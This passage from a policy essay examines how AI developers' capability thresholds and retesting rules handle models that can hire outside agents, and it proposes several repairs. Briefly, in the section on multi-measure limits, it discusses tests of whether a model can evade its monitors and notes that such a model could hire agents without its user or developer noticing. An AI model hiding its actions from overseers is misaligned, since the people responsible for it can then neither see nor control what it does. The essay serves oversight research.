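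They also worry that developers would keep discovering better training methods without using them, and could then advance very quickly once the limit ended. They see a further risk that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for later training alone to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. They still support the proposal because even a temporary delay is useful and companies could add other limits later.

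### What capability tests assume

A capability threshold avoids many of these problems because it depends on what a model can do, regardless of how its developer trained it. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that could help people with only basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. But a test for such a threshold still has to include the right resources, and the major developers describe those resources in fairly general terms.

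The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is the most explicit. Its tests are meant to approximate the most that the relevant attacker could get out of a model. Evaluators test a version of the model that rarely refuses, using its most capable settings and the best available scaffolds. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

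Anthropic's 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* had evaluators consider the resources of a realistic attacker, such as scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting. Google DeepMind's 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* aims to test models with scaffolding and other additions, so that the results reflect the systems people are likely to build with them.

All three descriptions could cover hiring, since a realistic attacker can hire agents and ordinary users may build systems that do. But hiring brings in someone else's model, and none of the descriptions specifies which outside agents are available or how much the system can spend on them. A developer could therefore test its model alone with an excellent scaffold and reasonably believe that it had kept its promise.

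### A stronger agent goes on sale

Suppose a developer must add safeguards if its model can solve 50 of 100 dangerous tasks. In January, the model solves 40 alone and 46 when it can hire agents, so the developer releases it with lighter safeguards. The next day, a vendor offers a new agent that can solve 70 of the tasks. The model isn't very good at delegating, but with this agent's help it solves 64.

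When a new agent becomes available for hire, a model can cross a threshold overnight if the threshold refers to what someone could achieve with the model. If it refers to what the model adds, the developer has less reason to act, because an expert could hire the agent directly and solve more tasks without the model. A developer should state in advance which meaning it intends, so that it can't choose the more convenient one after the market changes.

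In either case, the most urgent problem is the new agent, which exceeds the threshold on its own. The company behind its model should already have tested it, if that company has made safety promises. The original developer's duty to respond matters most when its model adds something the vendor's agent does not provide, such as an attack plan that the vendor's agent would refuse to produce.

Most retesting rules focus on changes the developer makes. Anthropic's 2025 policy required a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, or after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. A new vendor's agent wouldn't affect effective compute and might not count as an improvement in fine-tuning or elicitation. The company's 2026 policy includes regular risk reports, which could cover the market for remote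 agents if Anthropic chose to include it.

OpenAI's framework calls for new tests when a model's deployment conditions change significantly, for example when OpenAI releases the model's weights or adds a major feature. A change in somebody else's product doesn't clearly qualify. OpenAI also promises to watch for new elicitation methods and reassess its tests as needed. That could cover a new agent, but OpenAI sets no deadline. Google DeepMind uses an alert threshold meant to give warning before a model becomes dangerous, and it can test more often if rapid progress uses up the safety margin.

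The EU code has the trigger that best fits the hiring of remote agents. Developers must run quick tests at "trigger points" throughout a model's life and explain in their safety frameworks how they chose those points. The European Commission text lists time, training compute, user access, compute at the time of use, and affordances as possible triggers. A developer could therefore run a quick test every month and whenever a much stronger agent appears in a directory that its model can search. A bad result could lead to a full assessment. But the list contains only examples, so a developer could choose training compute alone and never retest when stronger agents come on the market.

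Even a fixed schedule leaves a delay between the appearance of a strong new agent and the next test. If a developer retests every six months and such agents appear at random times, the delay averages three months.

### Possible repairs

#### Retest when the pool changes

The simplest fix is to retest a model whenever the agents it can hire improve. Running the full hiring test for every new agent would be far too expensive, but evaluators could first give new agents a short set of tasks, then rerun the full test only if one of them did much better than the best agent in the existing pool. In the earlier example, an agent that solved 70 tasks would easily trigger a retest, while one that solved 43 probably wouldn't.

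Short tests would miss some specialists. An agent with data about one kind of industrial machine could do badly on general questions and still supply the knowledge an attack lacked. Evaluators could reduce this problem with separate short tests for each type of danger.

The main objection is that retesting comes after the new agent is for sale. If the developer hosts its model, it can respond quickly by adding filters or blocking certain kinds of hire. If it has released the weights, it can do very little about what a retest finds. Developers of open-weight models therefore need to consider future agents before release.

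#### Add a safety margin

A developer can allow for improvements in the agents its model can hire by acting before the model reaches the threshold. Suppose it retests every six months and expects better hired agents to add 8 tasks to the model's score between tests. If the threshold is 50 tasks, it should add safeguards when the model scores 42.

Ho and colleagues' method gives one way to estimate the margin. They placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale, where C is a model's capability and D is a benchmark's difficulty:

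predicted score = σ(α(C − D))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1, and α sets how steeply a benchmark's scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the predicted score is 50 percent. The best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year (plausible range 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

In six months, the best agent for hire might gain about 0.28 units. By Ho and colleagues' conversion, that gain would almost triple the length of the tasks it could complete. The score with hiring may rise more slowly, since orchestrators don't always choose the best agent or use it well.

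The main objection is that the margin depends on a forecast. Ho and colleagues' estimate dates from 2025. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen sharply since then, which could mean that capabilities will soon improve faster, though Radar Digital reports that progress in capabilities has not yet sped up as much. An average rate also doesn't predict a sudden jump, such as the release of a specialist with rare data. A very large margin would protect against both, but developers would have to put strict safeguards on weak models because of what other companies might sell later.

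#### Limit several measures at once

Kaplan would replace a single limit on loss with three measures: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether the model can evade the systems that monitor it, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent auditors would work inside each company to check the results. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also argues that monitoring and AI's share of development work deserve at least as much attention as model performance.

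Several measures are harder to get around than one. If a developer kept its model's loss high and relied on reinforcement learning, the model's capability score would still rise. The monitoring tests are relevant to hiring too, because a model that can hide its actions could hire agents without its user or developer noticing.

But the proposal doesn't automatically cover hiring, because a capability index built from solo tests doesn't measure what a model could do with outside help. Evaluators could fix this by giving each model two entries on Ho and colleagues' scale, one for its solo scores and one for its scores with hiring. The difference would measure how much hiring adds in general, though a large gain in one dangerous field might not be visible in a single number.

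The main objection is that outsiders would have trouble checking the results. When METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, it could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Even with full access, METR and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to interpret much of this evidence. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators also find it increasingly hard to measure public models' abilities relevant to AI research.

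#### Regulate the company

A law could apply to companies above a certain size or level of spending on AI, instead of to models judged dangerous enough. It would cover everything those companies build, including small orchestrators, internal models and agent directories. A large developer would still be covered if its algorithms improved, and regulators wouldn't have to decide how much of a hired agent's ability to attribute to each model.

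California's SB 53 already combines the two approaches. It applies its strictest duties to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Anthropic recommends another combination, a 10²⁵ threshold for large developers, which would cover more models without burdening small companies.

The main objection to regulating firms by size is that a dangerous arrangement may not involve a large company. One small firm could sell an orchestrator, another could remove the safeguards from a free model, and a third could supply private data, and all three would fall below the size limit. Lowering the limit would cover more of these firms, but it would also impose heavy duties on thousands of harmless ones. Revenue is an especially poor guide to danger, since a large bank may earn far more than a startup that sells a dangerous hacking agent.

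Company-based rules would therefore work best for the leading developers, whose models many remote agents use, but would have much less effect on a market that runs on free models.

#### Track groups of agents

To detect the patchwork AGI that they describe, Tomašev and colleagues suggest monitoring what groups of agents can do together. They would look for groups that routinely solve problems that none of their members could solve alone, and they propose tracking three things:

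- the most complex tasks that the best groups can complete
- how often new collaborations produce new kinds of ability
- whether some agents are forming stable groups that exchange large amounts of information

They also doubt that a group will become dangerous at a clear moment. Its abilities may grow steadily, so how fast they grow could be more informative than whether the group has passed a threshold.

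An outside evaluator could start with the first of these measures. Every month it could assemble the best group it could from the agents for sale, give the group a fixed budget and a private set of difficult tasks, and publish the score. Developers could use this score to decide when to retest and how large a safety margin to leave, without each testing the market themselves. The score would only be a lower bound, because the evaluator might not find the best group.

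The other two measures need records that nobody has in one place. Public blockchains show payments but usually not the work they paid for, and much delegation never appears there. Marketplaces and cloud companies would have to share their logs, which would expose customers' private business. Even with those logs, the amount of information two agents exchange may not show how dangerous their work is, because processing videos can involve huge amounts of data, while a short message could contain the one fact that makes an attack possible.

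The biggest objection is that a dangerous group of agents may have no single owner. If five companies' agents can carry out an attack only when they work together, each company can reasonably point out that its own agent passed every test. Governments could require all five to block certain combinations, but a user could replace one agent with a similar one from another vendor. Tracking these groups would therefore be more useful for deciding how to protect likely targets, such as hospitals and power companies, than for deciding which model to restrict.
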